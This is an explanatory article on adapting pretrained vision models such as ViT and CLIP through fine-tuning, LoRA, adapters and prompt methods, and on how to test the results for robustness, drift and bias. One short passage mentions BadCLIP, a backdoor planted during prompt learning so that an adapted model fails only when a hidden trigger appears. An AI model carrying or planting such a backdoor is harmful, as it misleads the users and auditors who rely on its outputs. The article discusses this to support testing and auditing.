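# Testing Adapted Vision Models: Robustness Evaluation, Monitoring and Bias Audits

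## What is an adapted vision model, and why does it need its own tests?

An adapted vision model is a large pretrained image model that someone has changed to do a particular job. Because the original network, or backbone, has already learned from millions of images, a pathology laboratory can adapt it to tissue slides, or a mapping agency to satellite photographs, with far fewer labelled examples than training a network from scratch would take. Adaptation may change every weight in the backbone or only add a learned border around each image. The term "adapted model" covers the whole new system that goes into use, which consists of the backbone, the added or altered parameters, an output layer and the steps that prepare an image for the network.

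The standard advice for deploying adapted vision models is to evaluate their robustness, monitor their behaviour and audit them for bias. How to do each of these depends on which part of the system was changed, which varies considerably between adaptation methods.

### From image to prediction

The usual backbone is a vision transformer, or ViT. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied an architecture built for language to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear map then turns each patch into a vector of fixed width, called a token by analogy with the words of a sentence. The model adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector that marks where the patch was in the image. It also places one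 extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information across the tokens, and a small neural network transforms each token separately. After the last layer, a linear output layer converts only the class token into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. ViT-Base, a common size, has 12 layers, tokens of width 768 and about 86 million parameters, while ViT-Huge has 632 million parameters.

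CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible image-text combinations. Training raises the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) of the N true pairs and lowers it for all the others.

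To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and encodes the sentences. If f is the vector for the image and wᵢ the vector for the i-th sentence, the probability of class i is

p(y = i | x) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f)/τ),

where τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the probabilities separate. The encoded sentences do the work of an output layer, so nobody has to train one. With this method CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples.

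The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and a bare class name does not distinguish them. Putting the name into the photo sentence raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5.

### What each method trains

Full fine-tuning is the oldest and simplest method. The developer attaches a new output layer and updates every weight in the network on the new task. Its drawback is storage, since each task needs its own copy of the backbone. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 tasks required a total of 24.02 times the backbone's parameters. Linear probing keeps the backbone frozen and trains only the output layer, which reduced that total to 1.02 times.

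Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters and freezes the rest. One form of PEFT uses adapters, which are small modules inside the transformer layers. An adapter reduces each token's representation to fewer dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to full width and adds it to the module's input. Training updates the adapters and the output layer.

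Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, leaves each pretrained weight matrix θ₀ frozen and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes

y = θ₀x + θ_Bθ_A x.

For a 768-by-768 matrix and a correction of rank 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. *BaLoRA* (2026), a variant, restates the usual procedure: θ_B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect at first, and after training the developer adds the product into θ₀. The merged network has the same shape and speed as the original, so nobody can tell from its architecture that it was adapted.

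Prompt methods leave the backbone's weights alone and change what goes into them. Visual prompting (VP) works on the pixels. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, learned one pattern for a whole dataset and added it to every image, by default as a border 30 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel colour image the border holds 69,840 adjustable values. In general form,

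y = h(f(u(x; θ))),

where x is the image, u applies the prompt with its learned values θ, f is the frozen backbone and h is the output layer. With CLIP as the backbone, the border raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 54.2% to 78.2%, against 83.1% for a linear probe. It did much worse on backbones without a text side: an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 (an older, convolutional network) averaged 25.7% with the border and 72.5% with a linear probe.

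Visual prompt tuning (VPT), which Jia and colleagues introduced, works one step further in. It inserts learned vectors P into the token sequence, next to the class token and the patch tokens, and trains them together with the output layer. In the shallow version the vectors enter once, before the first layer:

[x₁, Z₁, E₁] = L₁([x₀, P, E₀]).

Here L₁ is the first layer, x the class token, E the patch tokens, and Z₁ what the layer computes at the prompt positions, which later layers go on processing. The deep version gives every layer its own fresh set:

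[xᵢ, _, Eᵢ] = Lᵢ([xᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ₋₁]).

The blank marks outputs that the model discards because the next layer receives new prompt vectors instead. The frozen layers process these vectors exactly as they process patches, and the vectors change what reaches the class token through self-attention.

Prompt tuning trains few parameters. If a developer adds 10 prompt vectors of width 768 to each of the 12 layers of a ViT-Base, the prompt has 10 × 12 × 768 = 92,160 trained parameters, about 0.11% of the size of the 85.8-million-parameter backbone. The developer also trains an output layer, which for 100 classes has 76,900 parameters, nearly as many as the prompt.

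Text prompt learning applies the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that adding "a" before the class name changed accuracy on the Caltech101 dataset by more than five points. Their method, CoOp, replaces hand-written wording with learned vectors, so the text encoder receives v₁, v₂, …, v_M followed by the class name. Both encoders stay frozen. With 16 context vectors of width 512, shared by all classes, training adjusts 8,192 numbers. Given 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by around 15 points on average over 11 datasets.

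*Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2025), a survey of the image-side methods, sorts them by where the prompt acts and where it comes from. VP acts on pixels and VPT acts on tokens, a distinction the survey draws because papers often use the two names interchangeably. The prompt itself can be fixed, learnable or generated. A fixed prompt involves no training; the standard example is the points and boxes that a user draws to show a segmentation model which object to outline. A learnable prompt is learned during training and then stays the same for every image. A generated prompt is produced by a small extra network, which makes a new one for each input. The prompt's source affects what needs testing. With a fixed prompt, the result depends partly on where the user clicks. With a generated prompt, the extra network also needs testing, and there is no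 single prompt to examine.

The choice of method may affect accuracy less than the early papers suggested. Jia and colleagues found that deep VPT was much more accurate than adapters. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no such lead in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, after carefully tuning the settings of every method and comparing the methods on VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each.

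| Method | Trained parameters, output layer excluded (millions) | Accuracy, mean of three task groups |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0 | 61.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.8 | 70.0% |
| VPT, shallow | 0.07 | 67.3% |
| VPT, deep | 0.43 | 75.6% |
| LoRA | 0.55 | 76.5% |
| Adapters, two per layer | 0.77 | 77.2% |

### Why a test of the backbone does not settle the matter

An adapted model needs its own tests even when its backbone is frozen and has already been tested, because predictions come from the whole system. CoOp, for example, learns context vectors for the prompt and keeps the pretrained encoders frozen. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) describes these frozen encoders as preserving the pretrained model's capacity to generalise. The encoders are unchanged, but *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports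 that the context vectors CoOp learns on some classes of a dataset do not carry over well to other classes of the same dataset. The remedy it proposes, a small network that generates a prompt vector for each image, adds another component to the system.

A test of the backbone covers only f, but an adapted model deploys a larger function. In VP, that function is h(f(u(x; θ))), with some preparation of x beforehand and some rule afterwards for reading a label off the scores. The backbone alone outputs a vector, not a class, so any published accuracy for it belongs to f together with some output layer. Adaptation usually discards that layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, remove the pretrained output layer before fine-tuning and attach a new one initialized to zero.

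Each of the other parts can change the result by itself, most obviously the prompt. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Bahng and colleagues measured 5.1% accuracy for CLIP with a plain text prompt and 88.4% after they added the learned border, with CLIP's weights unchanged. Anyone who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the adapted model's accuracy by 83 points. Underestimating is the safer error, but a test without the border can also overestimate accuracy. On photographs of food and of pets, the border lowered CLIP's accuracy by about one point.

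VP's accuracy can also depend on the label mapping, which determines which output stands for which class. When the backbone has a fixed list of classes, the developer has to assign each new class to an old one. Bahng and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in a small test with cats and dogs. The prompted model scored 100% when "dog" was assigned to an old dog class. When they swapped the cat and dog assignments and retrained the prompt, it scored 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

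For CLIP the corresponding choice is the list of class names, and its consequences can be uglier. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs using a list that mixed labels for race and gender with crime-related terms such as "thief" and non-human ones such as "gorilla". CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35.0% of the images of children aged three to nine. Adding the label "child", with no change to the model's parameters, reduced that share to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, the share fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. An audit that used its own list of labels without checking the one used in deployment could have reported either 35.0% or 4.3% for the children.

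Preprocessing is as much a part of the function as anything else. A ViT cuts larger images into more patches, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the learned position embeddings may then lose their meaning, so they interpolate the embeddings to fit the new grid. Bahng and colleagues found it important to follow the backbone's own evaluation settings closely when learning a prompt. A border prompt learned under one way of resizing and normalising images may not work under another.

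Testing one adapted model per backbone doesn't show how the others will behave. Mai and colleagues compared PEFT methods using the same backbone and training data. The methods reached similar accuracy, but the resulting models made different mistakes and were confident about different images. Robustness and bias depend on where the errors fall, so similar average accuracy doesn't mean the models are similarly robust or biased. Even repeating a single method may produce a different model. Xiao and colleagues note that VPT results vary more with the random starting point than those of full fine-tuning do, and that small changes to a visual prompt's design or position can greatly reduce VP's accuracy. A test result therefore applies only to the trained prompt and system that were tested.

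Backbone tests are still useful, though they cannot replace tests of the system that people will use. A developer who runs the same images through the backbone, with a simple output layer, and through the adapted model can see which failures come from the backbone and which from the adaptation. The backbone also sets some limits on the adapted model. Xiao and colleagues observe that fixed prompts cannot take a model beyond what the frozen backbone can already do without training.

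### The recommendation and what it asks

In a paragraph on safety alignment near the end of their survey, Xiao and colleagues recommend "robustness evaluations, continuous monitoring of model behavior, and systematic bias audits" to mitigate the misuse of prompt-based adaptation. Adaptation steers a model towards a chosen kind of data, and a malicious actor could use it to produce or amplify harmful content, misinformation or biased outputs. They also recommend that developers thoroughly document models and training datasets and disclose any known biases.

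The threat is real for prompts in particular. The survey describes BadCLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor in CLIP during prompt learning. The adapted model keeps its accuracy on ordinary images but fails when a hidden trigger appears. Testing the original backbone would not reveal the attack, which depends on the learned prompt and the trigger. Still, misuse seems too narrow a reason for the advice, because honest developers can also produce a brittle or biased system without meaning to, and they are the ones most likely to run the tests. Someone who adapts a model maliciously is unlikely to audit their own work, so whoever receives the model would have to check it.

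A robustness evaluation measures how much of its performance the adapted model keeps when images differ from those it was adapted on, whether because of weather, a new camera or an attacker's deliberate changes. In continuous monitoring, the operator watches the model's inputs and outputs after release for drift, meaning a change in either over time. A bias audit is a planned comparison of the model's outputs or errors across groups of people.

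In their survey, Xiao and colleagues give no procedure for robustness evaluation, monitoring or bias audits. They don't specify which images to test, which groups to compare, when to monitor, or at what threshold a developer should hold a model back. They also consider the field's usual benchmarks a poor reflection of real-world conditions, so developers can't simply fall back on those.

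## How is robustness to changed images measured, and what does adaptation do to it?

Testers measure robustness by comparing the adapted model's scores on two sets of images, one that resembles its training data and one that differs from it. The result depends heavily on which images are in the second set. Full fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy on paintings and awkward photographs of ImageNet's classes, but nearly triples its score on pictures of wild animals from unfamiliar cameras.

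### Where the changed images come from

The easiest way to get changed images is to damage existing ones with software. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs, at five levels of severity. CIFAR100-C does the same with 15 types of corruption to CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes. Each damaged photograph keeps the label of its clean original, and because the tester has both versions, any drop in accuracy must come from the damage. However, software filters only roughly imitate real conditions, such as the way a snowstorm changes the light and hides objects.

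With a prompted model, the tester also has to decide whether to corrupt the image before or after adding the prompt. In VP, the software adds the learned border after the camera has taken the picture, so a test should corrupt the image first and then add the border. Corrupting an image that already has its border would also damage the prompt, which real fog cannot do. That order makes sense only if the system itself compresses or resizes the prompted image, for instance to send it to a server.

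Natural variants use different images instead of damaged ones. Four are standard for models adapted to ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected with the original labelling protocol. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of them. ImageNet-A also covers 200 classes, with natural photographs chosen because an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got them wrong, so a low score partly reflects that selection. Papers often report only the average over the four sets, which can hide large gains on some and large losses on others.

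WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, uses field data, which come from actual use. It includes iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted test images come from places that are absent from the training data, so the background, camera and lighting all change together. The usual score is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all species so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right. For FMoW, a set of satellite images also in WILDS, researchers report accuracy on the worst-scoring group of shifted images.

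All these tests need labelled images. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure, without needing labels, how far an image's embedding (the vector that the backbone outputs) moves when the image is edited. They make several versions of one image, for example at five levels of JPEG compression, scale each embedding to length 1 and find the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. The radius ranges from 0, when the edits leave the embedding unchanged, to 1, the worst case, when the embeddings spread evenly in all directions.

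A simpler measure takes the two versions whose embeddings differ most and computes (1 − cosine similarity)/2. This can give a score below 1 even in the worst case. For example, three embeddings spread evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is −0.5 and the score is 0.75.

Liu and colleagues applied both measures to six backbones from the CLIP family and from DINOv2, a Meta model trained on unlabelled images. The backbones were generally not robust to nine common edits, although vision transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size. One edit, a glass-like blur, reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on an unadapted backbone by 9.4%. Average accuracy on edited images was roughly a linear function of the robustness measure, so a developer can estimate the loss of accuracy with a simple regression. An adapted model with a frozen backbone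 may have the same weaknesses. But a prompt changes the embeddings, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement with the prompt in place.

### Relative robustness

Relative robustness is the share of its clean score that a model keeps on changed images. If P_I is the score on ordinary test images and P_O the score on changed ones, then

RR = 1 − (P_I − P_O)/P_I = P_O/P_I.

A model that scores as well on corrupted images as on clean ones has a relative robustness of 1, or 100%. This ratio can be used to compare tasks with different scoring scales, but a low clean score raises it just as a high corrupted score does.

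*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this ratio to compare 11 adaptation methods. In several cases, the ratio ranks two methods in a different order than their plain scores do. The table's last column is the product of the two before it.

| Task and method | Clean accuracy | Relative robustness | Accuracy under image corruption |
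|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, full fine-tuning | 66.75% | 84.86% | 56.6% |
| VQAv2, single adapter | 65.35% | 85.76% | 56.0% |
| GQA, full fine-tuning | 55.04% | 89.20% | 49.1% |
| GQA, LoRA with one module per task | 52.05% | 91.15% | 47.4% |

On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the adapter keeps a larger share of its accuracy, but the fully fine-tuned model still answers more questions correctly on damaged images. GQA, another question set, shows the same reversal with a wider gap. The last column is more useful for choosing a model for bad conditions, while the ratio better shows how much a given change of conditions harms a given model. The adapter's 0.9-point lead in the ratio on VQAv2 is also small, since each method's ratio has a standard deviation of about five points across corruption types.

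Relative robustness is meaningless when a model scores near chance. A model that guesses does about as well on blurred images as on clean ones, so its ratio is close to 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore struck out high ratios that came with very low clean scores. Most of these belonged to prompt tuning, whose two versions scored only 44.0% and 46.8% on VQAv2. On NLVR², where the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images, prompt tuning scored about 50%, which is chance level.

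Chance also inflates some of the remaining ratios. Full fine-tuning scores 73.0% on clean NLVR² and keeps 90.3% of that score, or 66.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so its lead over guessing shrinks from 23 points to 16, and it keeps only about 69% of that lead. NLVR² looked like the most robust of the four tasks partly because guessing alone scores so high.

Chen and colleagues tested CLIP-BART and CLIP-T5, in which a CLIP image encoder feeds a language model that writes the answer. They adapted the language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about adapted image encoders. The 11 adaptation methods were full fine-tuning and variants of adapters, LoRA and soft prompts, some with one module per task and some with a module shared between tasks. The team built 96 visual corruptions, made up of 19 types at five severities plus a blank white image. They also built 87 text corruptions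 from 35 types, which include misspellings, dropped nouns and translation into another language and back. The four datasets were VQAv2, GQA, NLVR² and MSCOCO Caption, where the model describes a photograph.

Corrupting the text did more harm than corrupting the images. On VQAv2, the single adapter kept 85.8% of its score under image corruption and 77.6% under text corruption, both at the highest severity. Tests with a blank image help explain the difference. The models still kept more than half of their scores on the three tasks that include text, so many of their answers did not depend on the image. Captioning, which has no text input, lost more than 30% on average under image corruption. Zoom blur was the most harmful image corruption, and character-level changes were the most harmful text corruptions.

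No method did best on every task. Full fine-tuning had the lowest ratio on VQAv2 under text corruption, but its ratio on GQA under image corruption was 89.2%, compared with 82.5% for an adapter shared between tasks. Giving each task its own adapter raised the GQA ratio from 82.5% to 86.2%, and sharing only half of each adapter raised it to 89.4%. Sharing a module with other tasks seems to have reduced robustness on GQA in particular.

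The study's most surprising result is that relative robustness fell steadily as Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 20% to 100% of each dataset, while clean scores rose. Adding trainable parameters did not reliably improve relative robustness either, and made it worse for two methods on GQA.

Relative robustness can fall even when accuracy on changed images improves. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on between 25 and 200 images per ImageNet class and tested it on the four natural variants. With full fine-tuning, increasing the data from 25 to 200 images per class raised accuracy on the variants from 48.1% to 49.3%. ImageNet accuracy rose more, from 72.7% to 78.7%, so relative robustness fell from 66% to 63%. LoRA showed the same pattern. A reader who saw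 only the ratio might conclude that the developer should have collected less data, even though the extra data improved accuracy on both sets of images.

### What fine-tuning does to CLIP

Mai and colleagues tested adapting the image encoder itself. They took CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, initialized an output layer with the encoded class names, discarded the text encoder and trained on 100 images per ImageNet class. Full fine-tuning reached 75.0% on ImageNet but averaged only 42.5% over the four natural variants. LoRA reached 76.6% and 55.9%. One type of adapter matched full fine-tuning's 75.0% on ImageNet and averaged 56.9% on the variants. The eight PEFT methods compared, which did not include VPT, each averaged between 54.7% and 56.9%. Mai and colleagues attribute this higher robustness to how little PEFT changes the pretrained model, which preserves its robust features.

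The advantage is real, but its size depends on the training set and the recipe. In the experiments of Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, with the same backbone and also 100 images per class, LoRA led full fine-tuning on the variants by 8.8 points instead of 13.4. With all of ImageNet for training, the lead was 3.4 points. Their results for the full training set also show what happens on each variant:

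| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Mean of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before adaptation | 68.2% | 62.0% | 46.6% | 76.4% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Linear probing | 77.0% | 66.4% | 43.7% | 70.0% | 45.7% | 56.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7% | 73.9% | 47.1% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 56.5% |
| LoRA | 83.7% | 74.0% | 49.6% | 69.3% | 46.6% | 59.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised scores by almost 12 points on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the training data, but lowered them by more than 11 points on each of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The mean fell by less than three points, which obscures these larger changes. LoRA's scores also fell on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but by less.

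Freezing the backbone does not guarantee that a model stays robust, as the row for linear probing shows. Linear probing leaves the encoder's features exactly as robust as before, yet accuracy fell by 6.4 points on ImageNet-R and 5.9 points on ImageNet-A. The loss can only have come from the output layer, which training had fitted to ordinary photographs. VPT also trains an output layer, so it could lose robustness in the same way.

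On other tests, adaptation improves performance on changed images, sometimes enormously. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran the same methods on iWildCam and on CIFAR-100 with its corrupted version at the highest severity:

| Model | iWildCam, familiar places (F1) | iWildCam, new places (F1) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before adaptation | 11.5 | 12.7 | 64.3% | 33.3% |
| Linear probing | 31.6 | 24.7 | 74.1% | 42.9% |
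| Full fine-tuning | 46.5 | 36.4 | 89.7% | 57.6% |
| LoRA | 49.7 | 35.9 | 89.9% | 55.0% |

In both of these tests, full fine-tuning does slightly better than LoRA on changed images. The most likely explanation is how much the backbone already knew. Before any adaptation, CLIP is good at recognising paintings and unusual photographs of everyday objects, and heavy retraining on ordinary photographs destroys some of that ability. It was poor at identifying animals in camera-trap pictures and at reading tiny, damaged images, so retraining had little ability to destroy and much room to improve it. Scoring the unadapted backbone on the changed images first would show a developer which situation applies. Without that baseline, a low score after adaptation could mean either that adaptation did damage or that the images were always hard.

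### Mixing the backbone back in

If fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge, one remedy is to restore part of the original network. WiSE, a method that Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022, averages the weights of the backbone, θ₀, with the weights after fine-tuning, θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Setting α = 0 gives the backbone, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Mixing them requires no further training, and the mixed network runs as fast as either original.

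Mai and colleagues extended the idea to PEFT. For LoRA, the two sets of weights differ only by the learned correction, so mixing them means multiplying that correction by α, and the layer computes θ₀x + αθ_Bθ_A x. For adapters, they scale what the module adds to its input. In both cases they also mix the output layer. WiSE improved the PEFT models on ImageNet and on the variants, but it improved full fine-tuning so much more that the ranking reversed. With WiSE applied to both, full fine-tuning beat PEFT on ImageNet and on the variants.

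*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists results from earlier papers in which plain fine-tuning of CLIP scores 81.3% on ImageNet and averages 59.1% on the four variants, while WiSE scores 81.7% and 64.4%. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared the methods within a single study on DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of objects as photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. They trained on sketches and tested on the other three styles. An equal WiSE mix raised full fine-tuning from 62.4% to 75.2% and LoRA from 71.0% to 75.6%, while unadapted CLIP scored 72.8%. On new sketches, the mixed fine-tuned model scored 80.4% and the mixed LoRA model 73.1%. WiSE therefore closed nearly all of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA on the other three styles, while full fine-tuning kept its lead on sketches.

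Full fine-tuning moves the network further from its starting point, so it has more lost knowledge to recover and more task-specific learning to keep. Morelli and colleagues measured this movement with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same images and gives 1 for identical arrangements. Similarity to the original CLIP was 0.40 after fine-tuning and 0.83 after WiSE. Averaging the two models' output vectors instead of their weights gave only 0.67. This supports the idea that mixing weights restores part of the original network's structure, although Mai and colleagues consider the mechanism an open question.

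WiSE fails when the backbone is poor at the task. On iWildCam, an equal mix lowered full fine-tuning's score in new places from 36.4 to 31.1, and LoRA's from 35.9 to 23.2. Choosing α more carefully helps, but Morelli and colleagues report that even the best setting for iWildCam, α = 0.8, scored 33.1 in new places, below plain fine-tuning's 35.6. Picking the α that works best under shift also requires labelled examples of the shift, and a developer who had those could have trained on them.

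Mixing adapted weights with the original ones has no obvious equivalent for prompts inserted into a transformer, as in VPT, because the original backbone has no version of the inserted vectors. Multiplying the contribution of LoRA or adapters by zero leaves the original backbone, but shrinking VPT's vectors to zero does not remove them. Self-attention uses the softmax function to turn each token's score into a share of the attention, and a score of zero still gives a positive share because e⁰ = 1. If all 197 ordinary tokens also had a score of zero, ten zeroed prompt vectors would take 10/207 of the attention, or about 5%.

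A developer could build such a dial by adding log α to the attention scores at the prompt positions. This multiplies each prompt vector's weight in the softmax by α, so the prompts have no effect at α = 0 and their normal effect at α = 1. Settings in between might work badly, since the arithmetic guarantees the behavior only at 0 and 1.

Other kinds of prompt are easier to mix. In VP, the developer can fade the border by multiplying its pixel values by α, but there is no particular reason to expect a half-strength border to work, since the frozen network learned nothing about borders during pretraining. In text prompt learning, the developer can average the class vectors from a hand-written prompt with those from the learned one, much as WiSE does with its output layer.

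### Averaging several adapted models

A related approach is to average several adapted models with each other. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues use a formula for the expected error of M models with averaged weights on shifted data:

error = bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M + locality term.

Bias is the error that all the models share on average. Variance measures how much a single model's predictions change from one training run to another, and covariance measures how much two runs err in the same way. The locality term grows with the distance between the models' weights, because the average of very different weights may not be a working network. Averaging five models leaves a fifth of the variance but four fifths of the covariance, so averaging models that make the same mistakes gains little.

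"Model soups" applies this directly by averaging the weights from five full fine-tuning runs on ImageNet into one network. This raised accuracy on the four ImageNet variants from 56.5% to 60.0% and on ImageNet itself from 83.7% to 84.4%. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues aim for the same benefit from a single run. Their method, GMixout, trains a random tenth of the weights at a time and holds the rest at reference values. At intervals, it picks a new random subset and moves the reference values towards the newly trained weights. GMixout averaged 60.7% on the ImageNet variants and scored 38.4 on iWildCam images from new places, better than full fine-tuning or LoRA in both tests. On CIFAR100-C it scored 62.1%, just under the five-model soup's 63.0%.

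Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, does the same for small adapters that sit after the image encoder. If x is the image's embedding and a the adapter's output, the final feature is

(x + ra)/|x + ra|,

where r, the residual ratio, sets how much the adapter contributes and so plays a role like that of α in WiSE. Developers with few labelled images often cannot spare enough of them to tune r. Roschkowski trains several adapters with different random seeds, sizes and learning rates and averages their outputs. The average was more accurate and more robust than any single adapter, and it was less sensitive to r. Because the adapters have the same form, their weight matrices can be joined into one larger adapter that computes the average exactly, so the system still needs only one adapter when it runs.

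### Robust fine-tuning since 2025

Newer methods try to prevent the damage during training instead of repairing it afterwards. Morelli and colleagues first examined what fine-tuning changes inside CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Only 19% of the features active in the original model were still active after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, compared with 43% after WiSE.

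Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the training loss. If Δr is the change in an image's embedding, Δs the change in its feature activations and W the autoencoder's dictionary, the first penalty is

‖Δr − WΔs‖²,

which is small when the dictionary's features can account for the change. The second penalises any feature that becomes active when it was inactive in the original model. Training can therefore strengthen or weaken the concepts that CLIP already sees in an image but can hardly add new ones. In one example, the original model called a pirate ship a schooner. The adapted model still registered "schooner" but gave more weight to "pirate ship", and classified the image correctly.

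SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.6% on the four variants, slightly above WiSE's 64.4%. Morelli and colleagues got nearly the same results, 82.8% and 64.5%, by penalising only the size of the change, ‖Δr‖², without an autoencoder, so most of the benefit comes from this simpler penalty. They call SAE-FT's gain over it marginal, and the difference is no larger than the variation between their training runs. On iWildCam the autoencoder helped more, scoring 38.1 in new places against 34.7 for the plain penalty. This fits the earlier pattern, since a model that has to stay close to a weak backbone cannot learn enough.

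Robustness can also depend on how long a model is trained. Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, extended the training of several earlier robust methods and found that a combined score for ordinary and shifted images fell as training continued, while their own method kept improving. Their method alters training images in known ways, such as changing the contrast, and adds a fixed description of the alteration to the matching text prompt. It also changes the loss so that all images of the same class in a batch count as correct matches for the prompt. It reached 83.3% on ImageNet, and its average on shifted sets was 0.9 points higher than the best previous result in their comparison. Because earlier methods can decline with extra training, a robustness score applies only to the checkpoint tested,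 and developers who train for longer need to repeat the test.

Rankings of these methods may not transfer from one backbone to another. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, ran existing methods on several versions of CLIP and found that none of the usual penalties, whether on weights, features or output scores, reliably preserved robustness across all of them. Their alternative compares the predictions of the adapted and original models on artificially altered images, where f₀ is the original model and x̃ an altered image:

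(1/N) Σ |f(x̃ᵢ) − f₀(x̃ᵢ)|².

A second penalty keeps the adapted model's predictions similar for an image and its altered version. The first penalty improved robustness more than the second, and using both improved it most. Yuan and colleagues report gains on four CLIP backbones, including a ResNet.

How well a PEFT method performs can depend heavily on the backbone. Mai and colleagues found that one adapter design scored 92.1% on the Caltech101 dataset with an ImageNet-trained backbone and 22.1% with DINOv2, while LoRA scored above 92% with both.

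### How learned prompts behave under shift

The clearest figures for learned prompts are for text prompts. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared CoOp with its successor CoCoOp, which generates part of the prompt from each image. Both used 16 training images per ImageNet class.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Mean of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before adaptation | 68.2% | 62.0% | 46.6% | 76.4% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
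| CoOp | 71.5% | 64.2% | 48.0% | 75.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| CoCoOp | 71.0% | 64.0% | 48.7% | 76.2% | 50.6% | 59.9% |

Neither method lowered the average on changed images, although both lost a little on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Linear probing with 25 images per class gave similar ImageNet accuracy, 72.0%, but only 56.7% on the variants. Like CoOp, linear probing leaves the image encoder unchanged and changes only the class vectors that images are compared with. But a linear probe can adjust each of the 1,000 class vectors independently, using about half a million parameters, while CoOp has a few thousand parameters shared by all classes and still relies on the frozen text encoder to produce every class vector. That restriction probably keeps the model from overfitting the training photographs, but it also limits what the model can learn. GMixout, which adapts the weights, reached 73.4% on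 ImageNet and 60.3% on the variants from the same 16 images per class.

New classes are a harder test for these prompts than new images. CoCoOp reduces CoOp's weakness on classes absent from training, but it makes predictions more slowly. Fine-tuning the image encoder has a similar side effect. Morelli and colleagues report that CLIP's average accuracy on four other datasets fell from 86.7% to 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also measured a fall with LoRA, from 75.4% to 71.4% on a different group of five datasets. A developer who expects to add classes later should therefore hold some classes back from training and test on them separately, because the ImageNet variants contain only ImageNet classes.

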